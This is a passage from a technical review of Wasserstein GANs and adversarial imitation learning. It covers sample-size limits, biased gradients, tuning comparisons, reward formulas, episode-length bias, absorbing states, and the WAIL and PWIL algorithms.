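Longer training would not remove the error entirely, because the WGAN-GP loss has a different optimum. *Wasserstein GANs with Gradient Penalty Compute Congested Transport* (Milne, 2021) proved that its minimum is the cost of a transport problem in which crowded routes have a higher cost. The slope of an optimal Wasserstein critic gives only the direction in which mass should move, whereas the slope of an optimal WGAN-GP critic also depends on how much mass is flowing, so it can exceed 1.

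### Too few samples

Even a perfect critic can only estimate the Wasserstein distance between two distributions from samples. With n samples from each, the expected error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where d is the dimension of the data. Halving the error therefore takes 4 times as many samples when d = 2 and about a million times as many when d = 20.

This is because each sample needs a close partner in the other batch, and a batch has too few samples to cover a high-dimensional space. Placing a sample within roughly 0.1 of every point in a unit cube takes about 100 samples in two dimensions and 10²⁰ in 20 dimensions.

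For images, d is the dimension of the thin surface on which they lie, not the number of pixels. Stanczuk and colleagues cite estimates of around 20 for CIFAR-10 and for CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They therefore drew pairs of batches from a single 20-dimensional Gaussian, so that the true distance was zero. With 10,000 samples per batch, the measured distance was still far from zero. Extrapolating to larger batches, they estimated that an error of 0.1 would require more than 10²⁰ samples, far more than any image collection contains, and an error of 0.01 more than 10⁴⁰. These figures are rough because they lie at least 16 orders of magnitude beyond the largest batch tested, but the trend agrees with the theoretical rate.

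Small batches can also pull a generator towards the wrong distribution. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a biased coin. The data are 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and the model produces a 1 with probability θ. The true Wasserstein distance is |θ − 0.6|, so θ should settle at 0.6. But if each update compares the model with a single coin flip, a 1 pushes θ up and a 0 pushes it down by the same amount, whatever θ is. Since 1s are more common, θ drifts to 1.

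With larger batches, θ settles at the median of the batch frequencies, when it should settle at their mean:

| True probability of a 1 | Batch size | θ settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 1 |

In the last row, the model stops producing 0s, although they make up a tenth of the data. With a batch size of 64, the error is at most about 0.01. That is still enough for the model to drop an outcome that occurs 1% of the time, because more than half of all batches don't contain it.

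The example assumes a perfect critic fitted afresh to each batch. A WGAN critic keeps its weights between batches, so it learns from many of them, and Bellemare and colleagues only conjecture that the bias persists in that case. They trained a WGAN-GP to fill in the missing right half of a face, and it produced almost the same completion whatever the noise, which would fit such a bias.

The Cramér GAN produced varied hairstyles and backgrounds. It replaces the Wasserstein distance with the Cramér distance, whose gradients are unbiased. In one dimension, the Cramér distance is the integral of the squared difference between the two cumulative distribution functions. But the Cramér GAN also measures distances between 256 features learned by the critic, whereas the Wasserstein distance compares pixels, so the greater variety may have come from the features rather than the unbiased gradients.

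### Accurate estimates and blurry faces

If WGANs work because they reduce the Wasserstein distance, then a better estimate of it should give better images. Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019), in *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*, tested this with four estimators, including weight clipping and the gradient penalty. The most interesting was the c-transform, which needs no limit on the critic's slope. The critic f scores only the real images x in a batch. The score of each generated image y then follows from theirs:

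f^c(y) = min_x ( ‖x − y‖ − f(x) ).

This makes f(x) + f^c(y) at most the distance between x and y for every pair in the batch. So the average of f over the real images plus the average of f^c over the generated ones can't exceed the Wasserstein distance between the two batches. Training the critic pushes this sum up towards that distance. Mallasto and colleagues found that the c-transform estimated the Wasserstein distance more accurately but didn't produce the best images.

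Stanczuk and colleagues repeated the comparison on CelebA with a larger network based on StyleGAN. The c-transform estimated the Wasserstein distance between batches very closely but produced blurry faces. The gradient penalty produced realistic faces even though its estimates were poor.

The distance between batches is a bad target. Stanczuk and colleagues measured the average distance from a batch of real faces to each of three other batches. It was 47.91 for a batch that repeated the average face, 39.44 for a batch of cluster centres (each a blend of similar faces), and higher than both for a second batch of real faces. A perfect generator would therefore get a worse loss than one that always produced the same blurred average.

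This happens because independent samples in a high-dimensional space are usually closer to the centre than to each other. In a 20-dimensional standard Gaussian, a typical sample is 4.5 from the centre and 6.3 from another sample. Choosing the best pairs reduces the distance between samples, but with small batches it stays larger than the distance to the centre. In their Gaussian tests, repeating the centre gave a smaller distance than using independent samples above about 15 dimensions. They also proved that, among distributions containing at most k images, the one closest to the dataset consists of the centres of k clusters. The faces from the c-transform looked very much like such centres.

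Small batches could explain all the blur described so far. Stanczuk and colleagues also attribute it to the Wasserstein distance comparing images pixel by pixel. Measured this way, a photograph of a person can be closer to a photograph of something unrelated than to one of the same person in different light.

To test this, they trained a generator without a critic on the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed version of the Wasserstein distance that is computable for each batch. With heavy smoothing it needs far fewer samples, and in the 20-dimensional Gaussian test it was close to zero with batches of 500. But the faces remained blurry and lacked variety at every level of smoothing they tried.

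That result supports the objection to pixel distances but doesn't prove it. With little smoothing, the sample-size problem remains, and with heavy smoothing, the quantity is no longer close to the Wasserstein distance. The title's claim that WGANs work because they fail is therefore too broad. The experiments show that minimising the distance between *batches* gives poor images. The distance between the full distributions is zero only for a perfect generator, so blurry faces can't minimise it, but nobody can estimate that distance from a realistic number of images.

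### A wrong distance with a usable slope

The generator never uses the value of the distance, only the critic's slope at its samples. A critic whose scores are ten times too small can still slope in the right direction. Testing the slope is harder than testing the distance, though, because the correct slope may not exist when the distance is between finite sets of points. If all generated samples are at 0 and all real ones are at 1, an optimal critic can have a kink at 0, where its slope is undefined.

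Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022), in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, solved this by choosing a critic first and then constructing a pair of distributions for which it is optimal. Their critic is a function u with slope 1 almost everywhere, built as the minimum of several cones. They drew samples from one distribution and moved each straight down the slope of u to create the other. Each sample's drop in u equals the distance it moved, so the difference in the average of u between the two distributions equals the average distance moved. By duality, no plan can move the samples a shorter average distance, so u is an optimal critic. This gave them the exact Wasserstein distance and the optimal critic's slope, even for distributions over 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 images.

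Korotin and colleagues tested critics trained with gradient penalties, spectral normalisation and several other methods. None computed the distance accurately in high dimensions, but many gave a meaningful approximation of its slope. Part of the original account can therefore still hold, because a critic can estimate the distance badly and still give the generator a useful direction. However, they built their pairs from randomly chosen functions, and the difference between real and generated photographs may be harder to learn.

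The critic's loss can also be useful without accurately estimating the Wasserstein distance. It can be used to monitor training as long as it falls when the samples improve, as it did in the original WGAN experiments. Arjovsky and colleagues said it was hard to know how close their estimate was to the true distance. Fedus and colleagues later trained separate Wasserstein critics to evaluate finished generators, and generators that had collapsed or produced poor images scored worse.

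But in the CelebA experiment by Stanczuk and colleagues, the WGAN-GP loss didn't fall as the generated faces got better. They explain that the loss measures the generator's performance against the current critic, which is also improving. A separate critic, trained against a fixed generator, avoids this problem.

### Equal tuning budgets

The early WGAN papers compared methods at a few recommended settings. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, gave seven GAN losses the same opportunity to be tuned. For each loss and dataset, they tried 100 random settings, picked the one with the best FID and retrained it 50 times from different starting weights. Nearly all the models used the same architecture. The average FIDs for five of the losses, where lower is better, were:

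| Loss | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log(1 − D) | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| −log D | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 | 27.7 | 69.8 | 42.3 |
| WGAN with clipping | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |

(DRAGAN adds a one-centred gradient penalty around the real data to the standard discriminator loss.)

Lucic and colleagues concluded that no loss consistently beat −log D, and that most could reach similar scores with enough tuning. Stanczuk and colleagues cite this as evidence that WGAN-GP's early success may have come from a lucky choice of settings. The results in Lucic and colleagues' table favor the Wasserstein losses more than these conclusions suggest. The clipped WGAN matched −log D on MNIST and had a lower average FID on the other three datasets. On CelebA, WGAN-GP had an FID of 30.0, compared with 55.0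 for −log D, a gap many times larger than the variation between runs. WGAN-GP did much worse on MNIST, so it did not beat −log D consistently, but tuning did not close the gap on CelebA.

The tuning budget had a clearer effect. When Lucic and colleagues tried only a few settings, they found no statistically significant difference between the losses, and a poor method could beat a good one if it had a large budget and the good one had a small budget. They also chose narrower ranges of settings on Fashion-MNIST and used them on the other datasets. The ranges for −log D transferred well, while the clipped WGAN was more sensitive.

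This finding can be reconciled with WGANs' reputation for needing little tuning, because Lucic and colleagues used an architecture that every loss could train. WGAN-GP's clearest success was in training architectures on which the standard GAN failed.

### Penalties on other losses

To test whether WGAN-GP's gains came from its loss or its penalty, Fedus and colleagues added gradient penalties to a GAN with the −log D loss. The standard theory gives no reason for this to help, since the Jensen-Shannon divergence doesn't require a discriminator with a limited slope. They trained each model with 27 combinations of learning rates and noise dimensions on coloured handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CelebA.

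The penalties made the −log D GAN less sensitive to its settings and raised its Inception scores on CIFAR-10, both at the best settings and across the whole range. It then performed about as well as WGAN-GP, while using one discriminator update per generator update where WGAN-GP used five. When WGAN-GP also used only one, its samples became worse on all three datasets.

WGAN-GP still had some advantages. It scored best with separate critics on the digits and CIFAR-10. On CelebA, its faces were about as varied as real ones at more settings, while the −log D models more often produced too little variety, even with a penalty. At other settings, however, WGAN-GP produced nothing that looked like a face.

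Kurach, Lucic and colleagues ran a larger comparison on 128 × 128 celebrity portraits and bedrooms in *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2019). They first kept the −log D loss and changed only how they constrained the discriminator. Spectral normalisation and the gradient penalty both improved on an unconstrained discriminator, while batch normalisation made it worse. In one comparison, spectral normalisation reached an FID below 100 after two tuning attempts, while the gradient penalty needed at least six.

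They then changed the loss, and spectral normalisation improved the images whether they used −log D, the Wasserstein loss or a least-squares loss. The gradient penalty sometimes helped, but finding the right weight for it took many runs. For a new dataset and a limited budget, they recommended −log D with spectral normalisation. Their fixed training length probably put the gradient penalty at a disadvantage, since they found that models trained with it were likely to improve with another 100,000 steps.

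These results suggest that the larger part of the gain comes from limiting the discriminator's slope. The choice of loss still matters, as the CelebA scores of Lucic and colleagues show. The results also can't separate the two losses completely, because a strict enough slope limit makes them behave alike.

The closer together a slope limit keeps the discriminator's logits, the less a standard GAN differs from a WGAN. If the limit keeps every logit between −0.25 and 0.25, for example, D stays between 0.44 and 0.56. The slope of −log D with respect to the logit has size 1 − D, so it is almost the same for every sample. The slope of the Wasserstein loss is exactly constant, so the two losses give the generator nearly the same update, apart from a constant factor. The discriminator's loss also becomes nearly linear. The two GANs differ more as the logits grow, and a slope limit of 1 still allows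 large logits when images are tens of units apart.

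## What changes when the discriminator's score is a reward

A generator learns from the discriminator's gradient, and the case for Wasserstein critics and gradient penalties depends on that gradient. A policy learns only from the discriminator's scores, which it receives as rewards. Each of these fixes therefore needs a new justification in reinforcement learning, and using scores as rewards also creates problems that image generators never have.

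### The policy gradient of a Wasserstein distance

Let p_π be the policy's occupancy measure, multiplied by 1 − γ so that it sums to 1, and let p_E be the expert's. By duality,

W(p_E, p_π) = max_f ( E_E[f(s, a)] − E_π[f(s, a)] ),

where f can be any 1-Lipschitz function of states and actions. Let f* be an optimal critic for the current policy. As with a generator, the derivative can treat f* as fixed. Only the second average depends on the policy's weights θ, which leaves

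∇_θ W = −∇_θ E_π[f*(s, a)] = −(1 − γ)·∇_θ E[Σ_t γ^t f*(s_t, a_t)],

wherever the derivatives exist. The last sum is the discounted return of an agent whose reward is f*. A small step of ordinary reinforcement learning on that reward is therefore a step downhill on the Wasserstein distance. It requires no slope from the critic and no equations for the environment.

Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, derived the same rule for any set of cost functions (negative rewards). They judged a policy by the largest excess of its cost over the expert's under any function in the set. The gradient of this maximum is the policy gradient for the cost function that attains it. If the set consists of all 1-Lipschitz functions, the maximum is the Wasserstein distance.

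They call the maximising cost a "local" reinforcement learning problem, because the cost is only a guide near the current policy. Suppose an expert always steers at 0 degrees, the learner always steers at 2, and the wheel turns up to 5 degrees either way. The distance between them is 2, and f(a) = −a is an optimal critic. A small policy step might move the learner to 1.9, which reduces the distance by 0.1. But an agent that fully maximised f would steer at −5, where the distance is 5. The function −|a| is also an optimal critic, and it peaks at the expert's angle of 0. Critic training doesn't favour it over −a, because the two functions differ only at negative angles, where neither driver steers.

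Even a critic with no such freedom can mislead an agent that maximises its score. If the expert steers at −1 degree half the time and at 1 degree the other half, and the learner always steers at 0, the optimal critic between those angles is |a|, where a is the steering angle. An agent limited to that range could maximise the score by always steering at 1 degree. Its Wasserstein distance from the expert would still be 1, because half the probability mass would have to move 2 degrees.

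The policy should take a small step, and then the critic should adapt. Ho and colleagues found that plain policy-gradient estimates were so noisy that training was very slow, or even diverged with larger steps. They adapted TRPO to keep the steps small.

### Saturated rewards

GAIL's usual reward, −log(1 − D), comes from applying the same argument to the GAN loss, so it corresponds to the original generator loss. The reward log D corresponds to the −log D replacement. Both rewards have the same problems as their corresponding losses when the discriminator is too good.

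Suppose such a discriminator gives three of the policy's state-action pairs probabilities of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001. Under −log(1 − D), the rewards are almost equal to those probabilities, so the policy gets almost no reward for anything it does. In a GAN, this would make the generator's updates tiny. TRPO instead selects the best policy within a fixed distance of the current one, and multiplying every reward by 1,000 would not change which policy is best. The policy therefore keeps changing, but the direction of the change depends on reward differences of about a thousandth or less, and errors in the value network can easily be larger than that.

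Under log D, the same three pairs receive rewards of −6.9, −9.2 and −11.5. These differences are large, but they come from how confident the discriminator is about examples it already classifies correctly. Further training can widen them without adding any information about which behaviour is better.

If the critic's slope is limited to 1, its rewards change gradually between state-action pairs. If one pair is at a distance of 1 from the expert's behaviour and another is at a distance of 3 in the same direction, their scores can differ by at most 2, however long the critic trains.

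*Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xiao et al., 2019) compares reward surfaces on the simulated Humanoid robot. It plots the reward over a two-dimensional projection of the robot's 376 state variables and 17 action variables. With 25 demonstrations, GAIL's reward was constant almost everywhere, while the Wasserstein critic's reward varied smoothly. The plot is better evidence about how the two networks extrapolate than about the rewards during training, because many of its points correspond to postures and torques far from the expert's. GAIL's reward should also become nearly constant if training succeeds, because the discriminator then outputs ½ everywhere.

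### Four reward formulas

With h as the logit, the common formulas give these rewards:

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Divergence it is meant to reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Jensen-Shannon |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | 2·KL(m‖p_E) |
| h | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | KL(p_π‖p_E) |
| −h·exp(h) | 0.24 | 0 | −19.78 | KL(p_E‖p_π) |

The entry for log D, where m is the average of p_E and p_π, applies Shannon and colleagues' result for generators to policies. AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), a successor to GAIL, uses the logit as its reward. With an optimal discriminator, the logit equals log(p_E/p_π), so the reward is positive where the policy goes less often than the expert and negative where it goes more often.

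The last formula looks odd because it gives a negative reward to pairs that resemble the expert's. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) introduced it in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, as part of an algorithm called FAIRL. They proved that, with an optimal discriminator, the expected sum of these rewards is proportional to −KL(p_E‖p_π).

However, that result concerns the value of the sum, and the policy learns from the sum's gradient. The reward contains the policy's own density, which reinforcement learning holds fixed. Take a one-step task in which the expert chooses each of two actions half the time and the policy chooses the first 90% of the time. D is 0.36 for the first action and 0.83 for the second. GAIL's rewards are 0.44 and 1.79, which correctly favour the second action. FAIRL's are 0.33 and −8.05, which push the policy further towards the first.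 If the policy chose the first action 95% of the time, the divergence would rise from 0.51 to 0.83. Differentiating the divergence itself gives a fixed reward of exp(h), or 0.56 and 5, which correctly favours the second action.

FAIRL nevertheless worked in its original paper's experiments. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it scored 6,607 from four demonstrations, against 6,024 for AIRL and 82 for behavioural cloning. This may be because its reward peaks at h = −1, where D is 0.27. Below that point, the reward still rises as the discriminator rates a pair more like the expert's.

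A broader comparison did not support this result. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents with varied settings, and FAIRL's reward did much worse than the other three in the first round. They suspected that the exponential in FAIRL's reward was the cause, because it can produce enormous rewards and clipping large rewards helped FAIRL significantly.

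### Rewards that depend on episode length

The divergences in the table assume that all episodes have the same length or end at random with a fixed probability. In many tasks, though, the agent's behaviour determines when an episode ends. A walking episode ends when the robot falls, and a reaching episode may end when the arm gets to its target.

The sign of the reward can favour longer or shorter episodes, whatever the discriminator has learned. The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, so each extra step raises the return, while log D is always negative, so each extra step lowers it. The logit can take either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the policy's behaviour from the expert's, so most rewards are negative and the policy can get a higher return by ending the episode quickly.

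In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how well an agent scores when its reward is positive but the same at every step. They replaced the discriminator with a constant, D = 0.5, so the reward did not depend on the expert's data. On Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, the agent still scored about 1,000, which was a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has imitated the expert.

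The same reward does harm on tasks that should end quickly, because the learner can earn more by delaying the end. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. An optimal discriminator gives D = 0.5 for the move from 1 to 2, D = 2/3 for the move to the goal and D = 0 for the move back. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78, and the detour earns 2.44. Looping between states 1 and 2 forever at these rewards would earn about 35.

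This failure occurred in tasks where a simulated Kuka robot arm had to reach a block, or push one block against another, in as few steps as possible. With the positive reward and 600 human demonstrations, the agent failed completely.

Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared reward formulas on six tasks, using GAIL with five demonstrations and PPO, a simpler relative of TRPO. The normalised scores, where about 1 matches the expert, were:

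| Task | Can end early | −log(1 − D) | log D | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | No | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Reacher | No | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Hopper | Yes | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Walker2d | Yes | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ant | Yes | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| BipedalWalker | Yes | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

The reward formula hardly matters when episodes have a fixed length, but only the positive reward works reliably when a fall ends the episode. Wang concludes that the bias towards survival may be less widespread than previously thought. But the tasks in the table that can end early all reward staying upright, so the bias helps the agent. The results don't cover the situation in which Kostrikov and colleagues found it harmful.

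### Absorbing states

The bias arises because an episode that has ended implicitly earns zero from then on. Zero is a poor outcome if all other rewards are positive and a good one if they are negative. Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) learns a reward for what follows the end instead. (The "critic" in its name is a value network.)

After a terminal state, the agent enters an absorbing state, s_abs, which leads only to itself. The return from the last real step T becomes

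R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γ·r(s_abs)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the second term is 99 times the absorbing reward. To let the discriminator recognise the absorbing state, DAC adds an indicator to every state, set to 1 for the absorbing state and 0 otherwise, and sets the absorbing state's other entries to 0. It does this for both the expert's and the learner's episodes. The discriminator scores absorbing states highly if the expert reaches the goal early, because they are then common in its data, and poorly if only the learner falls over. Kostrikov and colleagues found that inserting the formula's second term directly was much less stable than adding the extra transitions to the data and letting the value network learn their value.

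In the looping example, suppose the discriminator gives the absorbing state D = 0.5, so the agent earns 0.69 for every step it spends there. The expert's route now earns 69.7 and the detour 69.0, because the expert starts collecting that reward two steps earlier. On the Kuka tasks, DAC learned quickly from the same kind of human demonstrations.

Orsini and colleagues confirmed the effect on five tasks with variable-length episodes. Without absorbing states, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas. Adding absorbing states removed this advantage, and the best formula then depended on where the demonstrations came from. AIRL's logit did best with data from trained agents, while −log(1 − D) did best with human data, although the human data covered only two tasks.

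### The critic's arbitrary constant

A Wasserstein critic has a further problem with episode length. Adding a constant to all its scores raises the expert's average and the policy's average equally, so the difference between them stays the same. The critic's slope doesn't change either, so the constant doesn't affect a generator. It also doesn't affect a policy whose episodes all have the same length. If the lengths vary, the constant acts as a bonus or penalty for every step.

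Suppose a walking robot can either stay up for 100 steps with a score of 0.5 each or fall after 10 steps with a score of 0.2 each. Ignoring the discount, walking earns 50 and falling earns 2. Another critic, equally good by the Wasserstein objective, gives scores that are lower by 1:

| Constant added | Walk for 100 steps | Fall after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 12 |
| 0 | 50 | 2 |
| −1 | −50 | −8 |

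With the last critic, the robot gets the highest return by falling over immediately. Any constant below about −0.53 has this effect, and the critic's loss doesn't prevent one, because the output layer's bias only adds a constant and so receives a gradient of exactly zero. A constant can't be added freely to a GAN discriminator's logit, because a logit of zero means that a pair is equally likely to come from the expert or the policy.

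Absorbing states remove the problem if the critic scores them too. Then adding b to every reward adds b/(1 − γ) to every return, no matter when the episode ends.

In *Wasserstein Distance guided Adversarial Imitation Learning with Reward Shape Exploration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a critic with a gradient penalty and tried six functions of its score x as the reward. The raw score worked on HalfCheetah, where episodes have a fixed length, but did no better than random actions on the other two tasks. Three functions that are always positive, including exp(x) and the sigmoid of x, worked on all three tasks. With exp(x), adding a constant b to the score only multiplies every reward by exp(b), so it can't change which of two behaviours earns more.

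That fits the explanation, but the experiment didn't vary the constant alone. A positive reward also brings back the survival bonus, and the policy gradient of exp(x) is no longer the gradient of the Wasserstein distance. The learning algorithm also matters. On BipedalWalker, Wang found that the raw score of a Wasserstein critic worked very well with TD3, which reuses old experience, and poorly with PPO.

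A positive constant that is too large can also hurt performance. Wang compared the rewards D and exp(D), which both rise with D, although exp(D) is never below 1. D scored 1.01 on Hopper and 1.11 on Ant, while exp(D) scored 0.56 and −0.01. Wang attributes the difference to exp(D) giving the agent a high reward even for behaviour that is obviously not the expert's.

### Units and changing rewards

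A Lipschitz limit compares a change in score with a distance between inputs, and in control that distance depends on the units. Suppose the learner's position is off by 0.1 metres and its speed by 2 metres per second. The Euclidean distance is about 2.0, nearly all of it from speed. If we record position in millimetres instead, the distance is about 100, nearly all from position. Changing the units therefore changes which corrections the Wasserstein critic rewards. The Jensen-Shannon and KL divergences don't depend on the units, although a neural discriminator's training does. Images largely avoid the problem because every pixel uses the same scale.

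The usual remedy is to rescale each input to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Orsini and colleagues found that this often changed performance by much more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm, and not always for the better. Performance also depended on whether the means and standard deviations came from the expert's data or the learner's, and the better choice varied by task. They rescaled the inputs to the policy and value network as well as the discriminator, so the discriminator's Lipschitz limit can't account for all of the effect.

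Adversarial rewards also change during training. As the policy improves, the discriminator may rate the same state-action pair higher, which makes any value the agent learned from the old reward out of date. DAC reuses old experience, which cuts the practice needed by a factor of about 10. Whenever it draws an old transition, it recalculates the reward with the latest discriminator. The rewards are then current, but the value network needs more training to reflect them.

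Orsini and colleagues saw a related problem when they started from a policy trained by behavioural cloning. The policy usually got worse very quickly, because the discriminator and value network that guided its first updates were still random. In most environments, starting from the cloned policy brought little gain in the end.

### Wasserstein imitation with and without an adversary

Xiao and colleagues' algorithm, WAIL, keeps the adversary but uses neither weight clipping nor a gradient penalty. It trains a reward network r to maximise

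E_E[r(y)] − E_π[r(x)] − (1/4ε)·E[max(0, r(y) − r(x) − d(x, y))²],

where y is an expert pair, x is one of the policy's, and d is the ordinary Euclidean distance between them. The last term penalises r when its scores for the two pairs differ by more than their distance allows. A smaller ε makes the penalty stricter. TRPO then improves the policy with r held fixed, and the two steps alternate.

On nine control tasks, WAIL came close to the expert with a single demonstration of about 50 state-action pairs. GAIL needed more than 80 demonstrations to come close on Reacher. WAIL's objective contains only differences between scores, so its reward also has an arbitrary constant. WAIL still succeeded on Humanoid, where a fall ends the episode, so the arbitrary constant does not always prevent successful training.

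Xiao and colleagues also prove that the policy converges if the limits on its successive changes shrink quickly enough. The policy can then move only a finite total distance, so it has to settle somewhere. The proof doesn't show that it settles at the expert's behaviour.

PWIL, the algorithm in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020), drops the adversary and works directly with the transport plan. Each of the T pairs in the learner's episode carries a mass of 1/T, and each of the expert's N pairs can receive up to 1/N. The best plan depends on the whole episode, but the agent needs a reward at every step, so PWIL immediately moves each new pair's mass to the nearest expert pairs that still have room.

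This greedy plan can give a larger average distance than the best plan. Suppose the expert's states are 0 and 3, and the learner visits 2 and then 4. The greedy plan matches 2 with 3 and then 4 with 0, for an average distance of 2.5. Matching 2 with 0 and 4 with 3 would give 1.5. The greedy plan's average distance is never below the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of states, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance. In the experiments, the two distances were close.

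If the mass from one step moves an average distance d, the reward is

r = 5·exp(−5d/√n),

where n is the number of state and action variables. With n = 16, the reward is 5 for an exact match, 1.84 at a distance of 0.8 and 0.03 at a distance of 4. Because expert pairs fill up, the agent can't keep collecting the full reward by staying near one of them. When Dadashi and colleagues gave the expert pairs unlimited room, performance dropped sharply on Ant, Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

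The reward for a pair therefore depends on what the agent did earlier in the episode. But the rule is the same in every episode, so the policy no longer has to adapt to a discriminator that changes in response to it. The reward also has no arbitrary constant, because it always lies between 0 and 5. The survival bonus and the dependence on units remain. PWIL divides each variable by its standard deviation in the expert's data, and without this step, performance fell significantly on every task except Hopper.

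Dadashi and colleagues compared PWIL with DAC on six simulated robots, with ten runs each. PWIL's final scores were higher on Hopper, Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, similar on Walker2d and lower on Reacher. DAC needed less practice on HalfCheetah, Ant and Reacher. The largest difference was on Humanoid, where PWIL averaged over 7,000 from every twentieth step of a single demonstration. The robot runs at that score, whereas earlier work had counted 5,000 as success, which requires only standing. They tried 729 combinations of settings for DAC with 11 demonstrations, and only 7 averaged above 1,000.

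The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the adversary, because PWIL also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and started with 50,000 copies of expert transitions in its memory. Without those copies, it did significantly worse on Walker2d and Ant. Dadashi and colleagues didn't test WAIL, and the PWIL and WAIL papers trained their Humanoid experts with different algorithms, so the results can't be used to rank PWIL against WAIL.

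PWIL also requires a meaningful distance between states, which raw images don't provide. For a task in which a simulated hand opens a door, Dadashi and colleagues first trained a network to align video frames from 25 human demonstrations, then measured distances between the network's outputs. They ended each episode when the door opened and treated the end as an absorbing state, so that the positive reward would not encourage the agent to delay opening it. The agent learned to open the door consistently without seeing the demonstrators' actions.

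## Experiments on smoothing the discriminator in control tasks

In some algorithms, the agent learns only if the discriminator is trained with a gradient penalty, though it isn't obvious why the penalty should help a policy that never receives the discriminator's gradient. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) showed that the penalty was necessary in SAM, a close relative of DAC, in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Both algorithms are off-policy, so they keep training on experience from earlier versions of the policy. SAM's policy is also deterministic, meaning it outputs a single action for each state.

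SAM was trained on six simulated robots with up to ten demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. Without a gradient penalty, the agents earned almost no reward in 12 hours of training. Spectral normalisation of the discriminator helped slightly. Adding label smoothing, which replaces the expert's label of 1 with a random number between 0.7 and 1.2, helped much more, but the agents still fell far short of the expert. Agents trained with the WGAN-GP penalty came close to the expert. The penalty made little difference only on the easiest task, balancing a double pendulum.

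The original on-policy GAIL, which trains only on fresh experience, did not need the penalty to reach its best performance. The penalty slowed learning on Ant and HalfCheetah but sped it up on Hopper, Walker2d and especially Humanoid.

### From a steep reward to a steep value

Blondé and colleagues trace the difference to how the two algorithms estimate value. A discriminator that overfits the expert's data produces narrow peaks in the reward around the expert's state-action pairs. GAIL adds up the rewards from a whole run, so a single peak has little influence on the total. SAM trains its value network, Q, to predict the next few rewards plus its estimate of the rewards after those. A peak in the reward can then become a peak in Q, and later estimates build on it.

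SAM's policy learns by moving each action in the direction that Q says is uphill:

∇_θ μ_θ(s) · ∇_a Q(s, a),

where μ_θ(s) is the policy's action. So a slope does reach this policy, through the value network, and the discriminator's shape affects it. Blondé and colleagues also tried passing the discriminator's own slope to the policy whenever it pointed in a similar direction to Q's. It almost never did, and the addition didn't improve the results. The reward's slope only indicates how to score better on the current step.

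How steep can Q become if the reward is δ-Lipschitz? Suppose the environment and the policy are both deterministic and differentiable. Let A be the most that one step of the environment can stretch a small change in the state and action, and let B be the policy's Lipschitz constant. A change of size 1 now alters the next state by at most A and the next action by at most AB, so the next state-action pair changes by at most A√(1 + B²). Repeating this for every later step and adding up the discounted rewards gives

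‖∇Q‖ ≤ δ / (1 − γA√(1 + B²)), provided that γA√(1 + B²) < 1.

The paper prints a smaller bound, δ/√(1 − γ²C) with C = A²·max(1, B²), which is wrong. Its proof assumes that the squared length of a sum of gradients is at most the sum of their squared lengths, which is false when the gradients point the same way. For example, if a one-dimensional state s never changes, the policy is constant, the reward is δs and γ = 0.99, then the true slope of Q is 100δ. The printed bound is only 7.1δ, while the corrected bound is exactly 100δ.

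The condition on the corrected bound is strict. At γ = 0.99, a step may stretch differences by at most about 1%, and a walking robot probably exceeds that limit whenever a slight lean turns into a fall. The bound is always finite for a run of limited length, but it can be very large. If every step stretches differences by 5%, Q can be about 1,200 times as steep as the reward with 100 steps to go. The theorem therefore explains how a steep reward can spoil the value function, but it doesn't guarantee a smooth value function on the tasks in the experiments. The value network also only approximates Q.

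The penalty also limits the slope of D, the discriminator's probability, whereas the theorem requires a limit on the slope of the reward. For −log(1 − D), the reward's slope is D's slope divided by 1 − D. If D has slope 1, the reward has slope 1.1 at D = 0.1 and 10 at D = 0.9. For log D, these two values are reversed. Early in training, D is near 0 for most of the policy's behaviour, and there −log(1 − D) is gentle and log D is extremely steep. Blondé and colleagues offer this as a reason log D did badly in their tests.

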